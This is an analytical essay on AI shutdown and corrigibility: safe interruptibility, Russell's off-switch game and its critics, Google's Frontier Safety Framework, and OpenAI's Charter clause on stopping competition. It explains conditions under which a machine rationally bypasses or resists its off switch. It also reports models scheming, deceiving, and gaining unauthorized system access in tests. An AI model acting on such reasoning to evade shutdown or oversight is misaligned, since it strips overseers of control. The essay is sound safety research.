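
The press described the method differently. ITPro's *Google's big red button should stop AI becoming too powerful* reported that DeepMind had developed a way to stop robots from ruling humanity, which would fool an agent into shutting down by making it expect a reward. The theorems don't involve this trick. The closest idea is Armstrong's earlier one of compensating rewards, which the 2016 method doesn't use. ITPro also remarked that the company hadn't said when it expected to need the button, implying that it was a product yet to be released.

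TechRadar's *Don't panic* said Google was building a kill switch as part of the DeepMind system that had recently won at Go. Orseau and Armstrong make no such connection. It would have been awkward because DeepMind trained its Go program partly by policy gradient, a method that adjusts the agent's policy directly, and they say it is unclear whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible.

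Some coverage was better, such as the World Economic Forum's *What if robots decide they want to take control?* (2016), which correctly explained that the aim was to keep agents from learning to stop people from taking control of them. The phrase "big red button" comes from the paper's abstract, not from journalists.

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), by El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and two colleagues at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, called the popular description misleading because "installing a kill switch is no technical challenge." The hard part is training an agent that doesn't learn to avoid the switch.

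Their own paper shows how easily safe interruptibility is lost when several agents learn together. In its example, Adam and Bob sit in two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Bob's car behind. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he never does so when Bob's car is close, for fear of a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to drive too close, and Adam becomes afraid to use his brakes even though they still work. Giving each car a learning method that is safely interruptible on its own would not prevent this, because Bob's car is learning from interruptions to Adam's.

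El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed a new definition of safe interruptibility for systems with several agents. It requires that agents keep exploring and that interruptions don't affect how they update their estimates. Q-learning meets this definition if every agent can see what the others do, but not if each sees only its own actions. Suppose that two agents earn a reward only when they choose the same number, 0 or 1, and that an operator keeps forcing the second agent to choose 1. The first agent will find that 0 rarely earns a reward, and can't tell that the operator is the reason. El Mhamdi and colleagues propose telling every agent when any of them has been interrupted, and discarding those steps from the training data. Discarding data can cause bias, but they prove that it doesn't in their model. They left agents built on neural networks for future work.

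### An agent that thinks about the button

The theorems cover agents that might learn a bias from repeated interruptions, but not an agent that works out in advance, perhaps from reading about itself, that pressing the button would end its task. Such an agent could have a reason to interfere with the button before anyone had interrupted it. Russell and colleagues addressed that case separately, in what they called the off-switch game.

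When the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit where Armstrong was a research associate, announced the result, it accurately described interruptibility as formalising one part of what it calls "corrigibility". A corrigible agent accepts that it may be flawed and helps its operators to correct or replace it, whereas a safely interruptible agent only acts as though nobody will ever interrupt it again.

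Orseau and Armstrong illustrate a drawback of acting on that assumption with an agent that its operators shut down for an hour every night at 2 a.m. People would want the agent to finish or secure its work beforehand, but an agent that expects no interruption has no reason to prepare. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

Leike and colleagues say that policy-gradient methods are not safely interruptible as they stand, though a simple modification sometimes fixes them. This gap matters more now than in 2016, because developers mostly use such methods when they train language models by reinforcement learning. Language models also learn about off switches from the text they train on, before anyone interrupts them. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that, in tests, some recent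 models had schemed and even deceived people to achieve their goals.

### Is the paper a commitment?

The paper is a research result, so it binds nobody. Orseau and Armstrong don't say that DeepMind will use safely interruptible algorithms, test its agents for safe interruptibility, or hold back an agent that lacks it.

The follow-up papers give no sign that anyone used the method in a deployed system. Leike and colleagues tested it on a grid, and El Mhamdi and colleagues' results are theoretical. This is limited evidence of neglect, because Q-learning is safely interruptible without modification. A company that deployed a Q-learning system with correct logging would benefit from the theorem without having to adopt or announce anything.

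DeepMind's reputation probably did benefit more than the paper justified. CIO ran the headline *Google DeepMind’s kill switch research may ease A.I. fears*, and Oxford's own announcement, by Pickles, was titled *How Oxford and Google DeepMind are making artificial intelligence safer*. A reader of either headline could have concluded that DeepMind's systems were becoming safer, but the paper was about what would be true of certain algorithms under certain assumptions. The exaggeration came mainly from journalists, though. Orseau and Armstrong state their assumptions and list the problems they left open, and DeepMind researchers later published a test that one of the lab's own algorithms, A2C, failed. To blame the company for the headlines, a critic would need to know what its press office told reporters, or whether it tried to correct the headlines.

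### What Google promises now

Google's Frontier Safety Framework does govern its products. Version 3.1 dates from 17 April 2026, and Rijo (2026) found in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that it was still the newest version in late September.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) does not commit the company to keeping its models interruptible, or mention shutting them down. The nearest provision is a warning threshold called "Stealth and Situational Awareness". A model reaches it when it understands its own circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without extra safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control." Google must then periodically assess how much of this risk remains, including from risky uses inside the company, such as having the model build security infrastructure or automate AI research.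 If Google judges the risk from internal use unacceptable, it must add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

The framework lets Google accept the risk if it thinks the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. The requirement to reduce the risk applies to release and high-risk internal use, but not to further development. Google also notes that its security measures help stop a model from copying itself out of the company's systems, which matters for shutdown because Google could not switch off a copy running on someone else's computers.

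The company has been more explicit about shutdown in its publicity. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, announced that Google had expanded the framework to address models that might interfere with operators' ability to "direct, modify or shut down their operations." But that version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), described its misalignment thresholds as exploratory and "intended for illustration only", and set no conditions for release under them. It did add a review of large internal deployments of models that speed up AI research. The 2026 edition is firmer because it attaches a procedure to the threshold for undermining human control.

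That procedure has become part of Google's product work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a section of more than 25 pages on loss of control, which includes an assessment against the framework's thresholds. Outsiders can compare such a report with the rules and complain if Google skipped a step. They can't yet hold Google to a promise that its operators will always be able to stop a model, because the framework contains no such promise.

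## Stuart Russell's three principles for beneficial machines

Orseau and Armstrong asked how to keep a machine from learning to avoid interruptions. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the research agenda attached to the 2015 letter, asked why a machine would have a reason to resist in the first place. His answer is that engineers give machines fixed goals, and a machine can't reach its goal once somebody has switched it off. In the 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell proposed building machines on three principles instead:

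1. The machine has a single objective, which is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Whatever it learns about them comes, in the end, from how people behave.

### The model they would replace

Russell calls the usual way of building AI the "standard model". People write down an objective, and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. A reinforcement learning agent, for example, maximizes its reward. Control engineers, statisticians and economists work in much the same way.

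Giving a machine a fixed objective works in chess, where everyone agrees what winning means. Elsewhere, Russell argues, people are very unlikely to write down everything they care about, and a capable machine will gather resources and resist interference to achieve whatever they did write down. His example is the software that chooses posts on social media. If its objective is to maximize clicks, it can show people what they like, but it can also change people so that their clicks are easier to predict.

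Russell's second principle, that the machine is uncertain about its objective, is the unusual one. AI researchers accepted in the 1980s that a machine can't be sure of the state of the world or the effects of its actions, but most went on treating the objective as known. Uncertainty about the objective affects a machine's behaviour only if more evidence could still arrive. Suppose a machine thinks a customer is equally likely to value a trip at 10 or at 2. If it can never find out which, it may as well value the trip at 6, which is a fixed objective again. Russell's machines therefore have to keep learning what people want while they are in use.

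### Assistance games

The assistance game expresses the principles mathematically. Russell and three colleagues first published it as *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). The game has two players, a human and a machine. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on the human's preferences, which only the human knows. The machine starts with a probability for each set of preferences the human might have and revises these probabilities as it watches what the human does.

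Earlier methods for inferring goals from behaviour assumed that the person acts as though nobody were watching. In an assistance game, the person may act specifically to teach the machine, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the best way to act alone is not always the best way to act in such a game. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) includes an example in which a person cooks with a robot that doesn't know the recipe. The person sometimes waits instead of picking up an ingredient. Someone cooking alone would gain nothing by waiting, but in the game, picking up the wrong ingredient could mislead the robot about the recipe.

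A more recent paper, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), explains why passively watching a person isn't enough. Suppose the person's real goal has one best action, while a different goal has two equally good actions, including that one. If a machine starts out considering the two goals equally likely and sees the person take the shared action, it can be only two-thirds sure of the real goal, even if the person never makes mistakes.

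### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), by the same four researchers, applies this framework to the off switch. In the game, a machine has a possible action and an uncertain estimate of its worth to the human. The machine moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human (by disabling the switch, for instance). It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, proposing the action and waiting for the human to either allow it or switch the machine off.

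Suppose the machine estimates that the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. If the human always judges correctly, deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, because the human allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad.

Suppose the human gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. A good action then goes ahead 90% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 20 = 4.6. That is still much better than acting or switching off. The machine should defer unless the human is wrong more than about 43% of the time.

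By contrast, a machine that is certain the action is worth +5 gets 5 by acting, but only 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 by deferring to the same human, who can't tell it anything new and might stop a good action by mistake. It therefore prefers to bypass the human.

| What the machine believes about the action | Act at once | Switch off | Defer, human never wrong | Defer, human wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
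| 60% chance of +10, 40% chance of −20 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 95% chance of +10, 5% chance of −20 | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 8.45 |
| Certain of +5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 4.5 |

The middle row shows that the machine can stop deferring before it is certain. If the human errs 10% of the time, the machine starts to prefer acting when it is about 95% confident.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general result. If the human always judges correctly, deferring is never worse than the machine's other options, and it is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the machine is certain, deferring is optimal only if the human makes no mistakes. For a human who can err, they assume that the machine's belief about the action's value *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring is then

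Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C),

where π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value *U*, π′ is how quickly that probability rises with *U*, and C is the event that the human overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is the benefit of consulting someone whose answers depend on what the action is worth. The second is what the machine would expect to lose if the overruling were random, as if lightning had hit the switch. As the machine becomes more certain, σ² shrinks and only the loss remains.

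Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think a machine should always defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off. Designers also can't just make the machine as uncertain as possible, because a machine with no idea what people want is useless to them. The model also assumes, for simplicity, that the machine's beliefs follow a bell curve and that human error follows a particular pattern. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions typically unrealistic and solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of error.

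### If the programmers make a mistake

The theorem assumes that the machine interprets human behaviour correctly. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when a programming error makes this assumption false.

In Carey's example, the machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. One machine in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it assigns +54 to the −50 outcome. The faulty machine values the risky action above the safe one in either case, and continues even when the human tells it to shut down. The human's instruction is evidence about which case applies, but the machine has no way to treat it as evidence of a sign error. The disaster happens in 5% of games. Averaged over all games, the loss is 2.5 per game, which is more than the human can gain from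 all the other games combined.

Carey then hard-wired the machine to obey the shutdown instruction, much as Orseau and Armstrong's override replaces an agent's actions. The human can now ask for the safe action and shut down any machine that attempts the risky one. This strategy earns 0.9 on average. But the fix fails if the machine can reach the risky outcome in a way that bypasses the button.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had listed errors of this kind as a subject for future work. Russell's general answer is that designers should give the machine a prior broad enough that it never rules out the truth. Carey replies that nobody can compute with a prior that broad, so real systems will rely on approximations, which can contain mistakes. People need an off switch most when everything else has failed, and Carey concludes that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button".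 That seems right, and it doesn't conflict with the principles, since an engineer could build a machine that has reason to defer and also fit it with a hard-wired switch.

### Deference that runs out

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues raised a deeper objection in *Corrigibility* (2015), before the off-switch game. They considered making a machine uncertain about its goal and rejected this as a way to keep it correctable. In their example, programmers tell a machine to maximize people's internal satisfaction, expecting to express dissatisfaction if it does something alarming. The machine is unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, so it studies the question. It still resists when people try to stop it from drugging them, because it was never uncertain that it should maximize internal satisfaction, which was the programmers' mistake.

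Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of that paper and co-founder of MIRI, developed the point into what he calls the problem of fully updated deference. A machine defers because people know something it doesn't. But it could instead prevent people from switching it off, study them until it has learned all it can, and then act on its conclusions. A machine that can foresee doing this has a reason to resist shutdown now.

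Russell and Yudkowsky debated this in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. (CHAI is Russell's research centre at Berkeley.) Russell replied that a machine could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given the right goal a probability of zero. He argued that if the machine's goal ended up 0.1% off, people would still get at least 99.9% of what they could have had, which is probably far more than they would manage unaided. He also said that "keep watching" is itself an action, which the machine should propose to people first unless it is guaranteed to be harmless.

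Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops asking when further evidence is no longer worth collecting, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects any learning rule that people currently know how to write to settle on a goal far from human values. A machine with a perfect rule would not need to be switched off, but it still wouldn't let anyone do so, and nobody could correct the mistake if one line of code were missing.

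The blog post says the main question is whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. A 2018 result by Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, cited in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), gives some reason to think it could. The same behaviour fits both a person who pursues their preferences imperfectly and a person who perversely works against them, and favouring the simpler explanation doesn't settle which is true. The designers have to supply something besides behaviour to settle it.

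The post also argues that assistance games only shift the difficulty from writing down preferences to writing the rule for learning them. Russell compared this objection to dismissing a method for finding square roots because it isn't the answer to any particular sum. Yudkowsky agreed that the rule is probably much simpler than the preferences. So the principles may well make it easier to build a machine that does what people want, but they are less convincing as a safeguard if that attempt fails.

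### Is off-switching guaranteed?

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, uses an example from Russell's book to show how easily the result can fail. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob estimates that the booking's value to her could be anything from −40 to 60, with all values equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average and asking is worth 18, so Rob asks.

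In Neth's version, Rob is more confident, with values ranging from −10 to 90. Booking is now worth 40 and asking 40.5. If there is a 1.2% chance that Alice's answer doesn't reflect her real preference, perhaps because Rob mishears or she is deceiving herself, Rob does better to book without asking. In Russell's original version, by the same arithmetic, Rob would keep asking until Alice's answers were misleading about 31% of the time. Deference therefore tolerates much less error when the machine is nearly sure than when it is really unsure.

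Neth agrees that Rob can reasonably book without asking in such a case, since the odds favour booking, provided Rob's initial beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to protect people who can't specify the machine's goal correctly, and specifying its initial beliefs correctly is presumably just as hard. Misplaced confidence about a hotel wastes some money, but Neth asks the reader to imagine a machine equally confident in a plan that would halt climate change and permanently turn the sky orange.

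Neth also questions whether a machine would always value learning. The theorem assumes that the machine maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will revise its beliefs by the standard rule of probability. Designers might prefer a more cautious machine that gives extra weight to the worst case, which can rationally refuse free information because the information might be misleading. Following the standard rule exactly is also computationally intractable, so a real machine would approximate it. A machine that gives any probability to its own updating going wrong will sometimes do better by refusing to learn.

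A machine that follows the principles might not always defer, even to a human who never errs, if the two know different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives an example in which a machine has code for deleting files. Only the machine knows whether the code is for the old or the new version of the operating system, and only the human knows which version is installed. New code crashes the old system. The best plan is for the machine to ask before running new code and to run old code without asking. A human with the old system then knows that any request concerns new code, and refuses it. Running old code without asking benefits the human, so the example isn't an argument against the principles.

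### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the first principle itself. They argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, often while making a decision, so preferences aren't basic facts about a person that a machine could discover. People sometimes can't rank two options. Their preferences also change with experience and adapt to bad circumstances. A machine that serves someone's current preferences may lock those preferences in, while one that serves future preferences has an incentive to change them into ones that are easier to satisfy.

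They propose that an AI system should instead meet standards suited to its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. A good assistant would help someone think through a hard choice without pretending to know the best answer, and refuse requests to harm others.

Russell accepts much of the diagnosis. He says his approach has not yet solved how to handle preferences that change, or how to weigh one person's preferences against another's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree with him about uncertainty, since their first requirement for a good assistant is that it not presume to know what a person wants. Their proposal would also help people hold a company to its word, because an auditor can check a system against a written standard for assistants much more easily than against the preferences of everyone alive.

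### Too much, too early?

The economist Robin Hanson objected instead that Russell asked a great deal without a sufficient case for it. His 2020 review, *Russell's Human Compatible*, points out that Russell sounds modest, suggesting that superintelligent AI might be eighty years away, but wants the whole field to give up fixed objectives and build machines that consult a constantly updated model of what everybody wants. Hanson thought the case was insufficient because nobody yet knew what advanced systems would look like. He compared Russell's argument to warning people about nuclear weapons in 1500 and advised waiting for concrete designs.

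Six years later the designs are concrete, so the advice to wait no longer applies. But Hanson was right that the systems would be hard to foresee. Companies built them by training on huge amounts of text, a method that neither the standard model nor the assistance game describes very well.

Hanson and Russell also disagreed about whom a machine should serve. Russell worries that a robot loyal only to its owner would cheat everyone else in ways that are legal but intolerable on a large scale. Hanson replies that other people's robots would catch the cheats. Russell concedes in the book that nobody would buy a robot that cared equally about all of humanity, so it would need some extra loyalty to its owner. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that every developer with a realistic chance of building an impartially benevolent AI has commercial or political incentives not to.

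### Has any developer adopted them?

No developer appears to have adopted the three principles as a rule for designing its products, although companies disclose too little about training to rule it out. Some people who worked on the idea have also worked at these companies. Pieter Abbeel listed OpenAI among his affiliations on the off-switch paper, and his co-author Anca Dragan later joined Google DeepMind and co-wrote the 2025 announcement of its revised safety framework.

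One technical obstacle to adopting the principles is that engineers don't write a modern model's goals into it. They adjust billions of numbers until its outputs score well, and according to the Astral Codex Ten post, this process has no natural place to insert uncertainty about human preferences. Russell objected that this is true only of deep learning, and that future systems might combine deep learning with methods that engineers can program directly, as DeepMind's game-playing programs already did. His correction is fair, but the principles still have no obvious application to chatbots trained in the usual way.

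The nearest thing in common use is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique behind ChatGPT. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, people compare answers and pick the better one. Engineers then fit a reward model to predict these choices. They usually assume that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(βU), where U is its value to the person and β measures how reliably the person chooses. Finally, they train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. For a choice between two options, this is the same assumption about human error that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made for the person at the off switch.

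The technique therefore has something in common with the first and third principles. Nobody writes the objective by hand, and the evidence for it comes from human choices. But paid raters, rather than users, make most of those choices when they judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that the technique aligns a model with standards for a good assistant, however its inventors describe it.

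The resemblance ends at the second principle. In the basic method, the reward model gives each answer a single score, and the main model learns to maximize that score as though it were correct. Russell's criterion is whether the machine keeps receiving information about preferences while it is in use. By that criterion, the basic method is the standard model with a learned objective instead of a written one. A chatbot may ask what a user meant or check before deleting a file, but it does so because raters or engineers rewarded such behaviour. The method doesn't give the chatbot the reason to defer that the machine has in the off-switch game, so a developer can't cite the theorem as evidence that its chatbot will accept shutdown.

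### The principles as a commitment

Russell's principles are an academic's design proposal. Russell doesn't sell AI systems, and no company promised to follow the principles, so none has broken such a promise. Critics could accuse a developer of using the principles as reputational cover only if it borrowed their language, for example by describing a product as aligned with human preferences when it had only trained the product on ratings. Russell's phrase "provably beneficial" would be especially easy to misuse, since the proofs depend on assumptions that Carey and Neth showed to be fragile.

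Russell did not expect good design to spread through goodwill alone, so he hoped researchers would agree on specific templates for safe systems that policymakers could require. He thought companies might support strict standards early on, because one firm's failure could damage the whole industry. He was less hopeful about enforcement, because governments have done badly at containing malicious software.

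Russell's recent statements are much more urgent than the eighty-year estimate in the book. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported in July 2026 that he sat on a panel that graded AI companies for the Future of Life Institute. The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds, and described this as "moving the goalposts". Russell himself was equally blunt at a United Nations conference in Geneva that month. According to a campaigner's post quoted by Axios, he said that AI systems were "blackmailing, deceiving, launching nuclear weapons in tests" and called these results fire alarms that people could hear now.

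Russell also signed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. In 2019 he was asking engineers to choose a better design, whereas the statement asks for a ban that would apply whether or not they chose one.

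## OpenAI's Charter and its promise to stop competing

Unlike Russell's principles, which are about how to build a machine, OpenAI's Charter is about how a company will behave. OpenAI published it in April 2018, when it was a non-profit laboratory. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that was close to AGI and to help it instead, a promise that an ordinary business would be unlikely to make.

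OpenAI created a commercial arm in 2019 to pay for its research. In October 2025 it turned that arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The original non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion. If the company kept the Charter's promise to stop competing, its investors could lose a great deal of money.

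### The Charter clause by clause

OpenAI's Charter begins with the company's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI hopes to build AGI itself, but would also "consider our mission fulfilled" if its work helped someone else to build it safely. The Charter then groups its promises under four headings: broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperation.

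| What OpenAI promises | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| To use its influence over AGI for the benefit of all | Very little, because people disagree about what benefits everyone |
| To avoid enabling uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power" | Individual contracts, if they become public, but OpenAI decides what is undue |
| To act diligently to minimize conflicts of interest | Executives' and directors' outside investments, if they become public |
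| To do the research needed to make AGI safe, and get others to adopt it | How much research OpenAI publishes, but not whether it is enough |
| To stop competing with, and assist, a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI | Whether OpenAI has stopped, but not whether it should have |
| To stay at the cutting edge of AI | How its released models compare with rivals' models |
| To cooperate with other institutions and share safety and policy research | Joint projects and publications |

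The promise to share research is weaker than it looks. In 2018 OpenAI was publishing most of its AI research, but it warned in the Charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. Publishing less therefore breaks the promise only if the real reason is commercial, which outsiders can rarely establish.

Critics have more evidence about conflicts of interest, thanks to documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile review from October 2026, reports that chief executive Sam Altman holds more than $2 billion in personal stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and board member Adam D'Angelo all own shares in Cerebras, a chip maker with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract around the end of 2025. These conflicts are large, but they don't prove a breach, because OpenAI promised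 only to minimize conflicts that could compromise broad benefit. Critics would also need to know what part the three men played in the decision to sign the Cerebras contract.

OpenAI also wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is normally a legal duty to act in another party's interests, which that party can sue to enforce, but humanity as a whole cannot sue. In the United States, state attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf, which is why the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated with OpenAI over its restructuring.

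The better OpenAI keeps its promise to stay at the cutting edge, the less likely its promise to stop competing will ever apply. As long as OpenAI leads, no rival can come close to AGI before it does.

### What the stop-and-assist clause leaves open

OpenAI judges whether a rival qualifies, and it doesn't define "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious", so it could find a reason to reject almost any rival. Anthropic is the obvious candidate for help, since former OpenAI staff founded it and it has a strong reputation for safety. But OpenAI could point out that Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, have gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during testing.

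The rival must also come close to building AGI "before we do". In a tight race, OpenAI could say that it is just as close as the rival, so this condition isn't met. That makes the clause weakest in the situation that prompted it, since OpenAI said it was worried that companies racing to build AGI might not leave time for safety precautions.

OpenAI's suggested trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but OpenAI doesn't say whose estimate counts, or whether success means building AGI at all or building it first. Suppose OpenAI's forecasters see an 80% chance that somebody will build AGI within two years, with a 30% chance that OpenAI is first and a 25% chance each for Anthropic and Google. If success means being first, neither rival meets the condition, even though AGI is probably imminent. If success means building AGI at all, each rival might have a 60% chance, since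 a company that comes second has still built it. Both rivals would then meet the condition, and OpenAI hasn't said how it would choose which to help.

The two-year figure is only an example. OpenAI says that a typical condition "might be" this one and that it will work out the details in "case-by-case agreements." The figure is useful evidence of what OpenAI had in mind in 2018, but meeting it doesn't entitle a rival to OpenAI's help.

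Those agreements would have to settle nearly everything else. OpenAI might stop training new models, stop selling existing ones, or both. Its assistance might mean staff, computers, money or a full merger. The rival would have to accept the help, and two leading companies that agreed not to compete would need to satisfy competition authorities. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the restructuring, asked OpenAI in November 2025 to disclose how it would carry out the clause. The campaign was still asking in September 2026, and observed that OpenAI had given little public indication of how it regarded the obligation (Not For Private Gain, 2026).

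### Microsoft's veto

OpenAI's staff fought over the clause when the company was negotiating its 2019 investment deal with Microsoft. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes an account of the dispute from Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's April 2026 investigation of Altman in *The New Yorker*. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The first was to preserve the clause, which staff called "merge and assist", and Altman agreed to it. As the deal was about to close, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud to him. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled. Altman says he doesn't remember the episode.

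Much of this story comes from Amodei's side, and he now runs one of OpenAI's main rivals. Tech Brew, a business newsletter, traces the demand to his notes. But if the provision existed as described, within about a year of publishing the Charter OpenAI had given an investor a veto over the most complete way of keeping its promise. It could still have helped a rival in other ways, such as lending it staff or computing power.

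The Microsoft contract also provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI could then have chosen not to sell AGI at all. Not For Private Gain reported that the 2025 restructuring removed that option. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), whose blog tracks the clause's changing wording, what was left of the clause appeared to end on 27 April 2026.

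### Has a rival already met the condition?

In 2026 a post on the blog mlumiste argued that the example condition in OpenAI's charter now holds and that the company should give up the race. daily.dev's *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race* summarizes the reasoning. Altman's predictions for AGI's arrival had shortened to roughly two years, and public rankings put OpenAI's best GPT models behind those of Anthropic and Google. If both are right, a rival probably has a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. The blogger's larger aim was to show how far OpenAI's founding ideals had drifted from its incentives and how the meaning of AGI had shifted.

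Farrow and Marantz quote Altman as writing in June 2025 that "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," and suggest that this was arguably the moment for OpenAI to start cooperating with other companies. Not For Private Gain noted that, as of September 2026, Altman expected OpenAI to have an internal system by the end of the year that he would call AGI.

The best reply is that Altman's forecast in that last prediction was about OpenAI's own progress. He expected his company to reach AGI within months, so he was hardly conceding that a rival would get there first. The rankings don't help much either, because they compare released models, and the leading developers have stronger unreleased ones. Even a rival that was clearly ahead would still have to be value-aligned and safety-conscious in OpenAI's judgement.

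So the post doesn't establish that OpenAI has broken its promise. But OpenAI could give most of this reply at any time, however close a rival came. OpenAI's chief executive says AGI is very near, and several other companies build models about as good as OpenAI's. A company that took the clause seriously would by now have explained why it doesn't apply, and ideally would have published its own estimate of its rivals' chances.

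### Two sets of principles

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which lists five principles that guide its work: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It contains no promise to stop competing and doesn't mention the Charter.

The passage closest to the old clause appears under resilience. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work." This is broader than the old clause in that it could apply even when OpenAI is in the lead, but it is otherwise much weaker. It is a prediction about what OpenAI will need to do, and it doesn't commit OpenAI to helping a rival or specify what would trigger the collaboration and who would decide when to proceed.

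Under adaptability, Altman promises that OpenAI will be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change." The document falls short of that promise because it omits the Charter's clause about stopping competition without explaining why. heise online found the new text more personal, conciliatory and political than the 2018 one.

OpenAI hasn't formally withdrawn the Charter. It was still on the company's website in June, with an introduction describing it as the principles OpenAI uses to carry out its mission. That same month, OpenAI (2026) said in a public policy agenda that its work "is guided by five core principles", meaning Altman's. The Charter, including the clause, was still online in September. OpenAI therefore has two sets of guiding principles, and only the Charter commits it to stop competing with another developer.

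A respectable argument for dropping the clause is that standing down could concentrate power in a competitor. If OpenAI gave its resources to Anthropic, for example, Anthropic would become far more powerful. OpenAI has since come close to making this argument. *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman published for OpenAI on 30 November 2026, proposes shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. It also says that, from a commercial perspective, competition "helps prevent a concentration of power." The 2018 Charter already contained this tension, because it also committed OpenAI to avoid unduly concentrating power. But OpenAI made the promise in 2018 despite knowing about this danger, and it hasn't given the danger as its reason for leaving the clause out.

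### The mission statement loses "safely"

American non-profits describe their mission every year in a public tax filing. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that OpenAI had removed the word "safely" from its statement, which had earlier described building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the filings year by year and found no change in 2023. In the 2024 filing, OpenAI cut the statement to a single sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

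Critics treat the removal of "safely" from the mission statement on OpenAI's tax form as an admission that the company has dropped safety from its mission. *OpenAI Report Card* lists the edit under that heading, alongside the closure of four safety teams in about two years. The closures are better evidence than the edit, because the new sentence is almost word for word the mission statement from the 2018 Charter, which never contained "safely" either. In the Charter's next sentence, OpenAI does promise to try to build "safe and beneficial AGI". The certificate of incorporation legally defines the non-profit's purpose, so changing the tax form didn't release the directors from any duty.

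The loss of the words about financial return may matter more. OpenAI had used them to tell readers that it didn't need to make money for anyone, which was plainly no longer true by the time of the restructuring.

### What the agreement with California requires

OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its restructuring. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (27 October 2025) sets out what OpenAI agreed to in return. Delaware issued a similar statement.

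The memorandum's fourth paragraph says that the public benefit corporation (PBC) "will publish" the Charter, which "describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission." This commits OpenAI to publishing the Charter, but not to following each promise in it. The memorandum doesn't include the stop-and-assist clause.

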